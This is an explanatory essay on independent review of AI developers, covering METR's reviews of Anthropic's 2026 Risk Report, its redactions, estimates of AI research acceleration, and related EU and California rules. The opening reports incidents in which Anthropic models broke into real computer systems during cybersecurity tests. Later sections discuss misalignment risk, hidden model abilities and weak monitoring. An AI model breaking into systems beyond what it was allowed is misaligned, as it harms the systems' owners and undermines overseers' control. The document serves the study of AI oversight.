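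Preparing material for an outside reviewer can help a developer find incidents it missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff who were later assembling transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

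Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found no other incident as serious. At one transcript a minute, a person would need about 77 working years to read the 9.2 million. Even a reviewer with access to everything therefore depends on a search tool, which in this case was Anthropic's own model.

### Two reviews of one risk report

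Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a redacted public version and a private version that METR could read. METR reviewed two of its sections separately, on different terms.

The October review concerned misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the private version because the work began before METR had employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording and details but none of its conclusions.

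The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

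The public version sets out the company's case in eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Any reader can judge whether the conclusion follows from these claims, but only someone with the private version can judge whether the withheld examples justify METR's lower opinion of the monitoring. There is some reason to believe METR on this point, since Anthropic could have blocked the unflattering finding but didn't. However, outsiders might never learn of a review that a company did block.

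The second review concerned automated research, for which Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold of AI progress at twice its earlier pace, if AI is plausibly the cause. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report on this point. According to the public version, AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

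METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but suggested that Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

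The public version gave the direction of the estimate but left out the uncertainty about it. No blacked-out passage showed readers that something was missing, so this kind of omission is harder to notice than the missing gene sequence in the botulinum paper. METR could see it only by comparing the two versions.

METR (2026) had found a smaller error in the same part of an earlier report, Anthropic's February assessment, where the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

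### A conclusion without most of its evidence

On the same day as the second review, METR published a much larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They conducted about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined data on test scores, computing, headcount and the company's use of AI.

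They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

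The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Using models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

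Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could support a different story, with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. The scores of unreleased models rule that story out, in Mowshowitz's view, but outsiders can't run those models to check the scores. Readers can therefore check some of METR's findings much better than others:

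| METR's finding | What a reader can check | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores are rising 1.9 times as fast | Scores of released models; how the estimate changes with the method | Scores of unreleased models |
| Progress has roughly doubled overall | Whether the public scores are consistent with this | METR's reading of the evidence that Anthropic redacted |
| AI now causes most of the acceleration | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the reasons | METR's judgement |
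| No bottleneck is in sight that would prevent further acceleration | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the analysis | METR's judgement |

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra tries another kind of check, working out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be for the doubling to make sense. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version.

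1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing for training. Suppose methods used to contribute a growth rate of a, and computing contributed c. If c has not changed, doubling the total of a + c requires methods to contribute 2a + c, which is 2 + c/a times as much as before. If c is between half of a and all of it, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra reaches the same range, then widens it to between two and three because the size of the acceleration is uncertain.
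2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery depends on the square root of labour. Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. As researchers use up the easy ideas, each new one takes more work. Allowing for this, Cotra suggests about ten times.

Anthropic's staff have informally estimated that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. But Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain, and the staff estimates come from inside the company. In its review of the February report, METR warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to questions like this. The match makes the public figures more consistent with each other, but it adds no evidence from the redacted material.

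A second opinion would help, because METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team with the same access to Anthropic might have disagreed with METR, just as members of the H5N1 board disagreed over a manuscript they had all read.

Readers have some grounds for trusting METR's judgement. It took no payment from Anthropic for the study and has publicly disagreed with the company several times. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not depend on developers for money, though it does depend on them for access. METR acknowledges receiving free tokens, or model use, from several companies. In the Anthropic study it used most of its tokens to analyse data. Those tokens were probably for Claude, which would mean that Anthropic's model helped to analyse Anthropic's own records.

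The stated reason for the redactions is also hard to assess. If a research method makes AI progress much faster, publishing it might help less careful developers catch up, which Bostrom would call an information hazard. It would also help Anthropic's competitors. Either motive would lead to the same redactions, so a reader who can't see the material can't tell how much of it is dangerous and how much is only commercially valuable.

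### How embedded review differs from a data enclave

Embedded reviewers and the economist in the ONS enclave both go to the data instead of receiving it. The rest of the arrangement is quite different:

| | Data enclave at the ONS | METR's study at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get in | Any researcher who meets published requirements | Staff of an organisation that Anthropic agreed to admit |
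| Who approves the project | The data owners and a panel with at least one independent member | Anthropic and METR |
| Where the work happens | On systems the ONS controls | Inside the company under review |
| Who checks the output | ONS staff | Anthropic |
| What the checker looks for | Facts about identifiable people or businesses | Non-public information, especially anything that could help rivals |
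| Who can repeat the work | Another accredited researcher with an approved project | Only someone who reaches a new agreement with Anthropic |

The output check is the most important difference. An ONS checker who blanks a small count in a table of incomes usually has no stake in what the table shows, but Anthropic was checking a report about itself while preparing to sell shares to the public. The ONS threshold is also public, so the economist can redesign a table to meet it. METR has no equivalent rule for working out in advance how much detail about a research method would be acceptable.

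METR's critics can read its table of redactions, but they have no standard way to apply for the underlying data. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the study at all, and suggests that the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

Embedded review allows more follow-up than an enclave. An economist using an enclave can work only with the records in an approved project, while an embedded reviewer can interview the people who produced the data and ask for more when something looks odd. Double-blind evaluations have so far allowed even less follow-up than enclaves. With embedded review, however, the company learns what its reviewers are asking about, which would be a problem if they were using secret test questions.

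This arrangement suits some artifacts better than others. Weights can stay on the company's servers while reviewers test them. An embedded reviewer who finds a jailbreak can report it privately and publish the failure rate, but still knows the jailbreak's text after leaving. Internal code may be the hardest to discuss in public, because a rival could learn what to try from even a general description of a training method.

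### What the rules require

The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm, companies that sign the code commit to giving independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as quoted by Hurel and colleagues. Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards.

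The code lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed assessment, or if the company searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The code also doesn't define "sufficient", so an evaluator who wants to fine-tune a model and a developer who offers only queries could both claim to be following it. Hurel and colleagues suggest Charnock and colleagues' three levels of access as a possible common standard.

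Signatories to the code give the EU's AI Office their full safety reports, redacted only where national security law requires it, while any public summary can leave out sensitive details. At least one body outside the company can then compare the two versions, as METR did with Anthropic's.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require outside evaluation.

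The law lets developers redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

A reader of a redacted document should at least know what kind of information is missing and why. But under the law, developers can justify a redaction by citing trade secrets as readily as public safety. The law also covers only what developers publish to comply with it, so an outside evaluator that wants to tell readers about redactions in its own report has to negotiate the right to do so, as METR did.

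Keeping the originals lets investigators examine them later, though the law gives other researchers no right to see them. A developer could also publish a hash of each original, so that a court or regulator that obtained the document four years later could confirm nobody had changed it.
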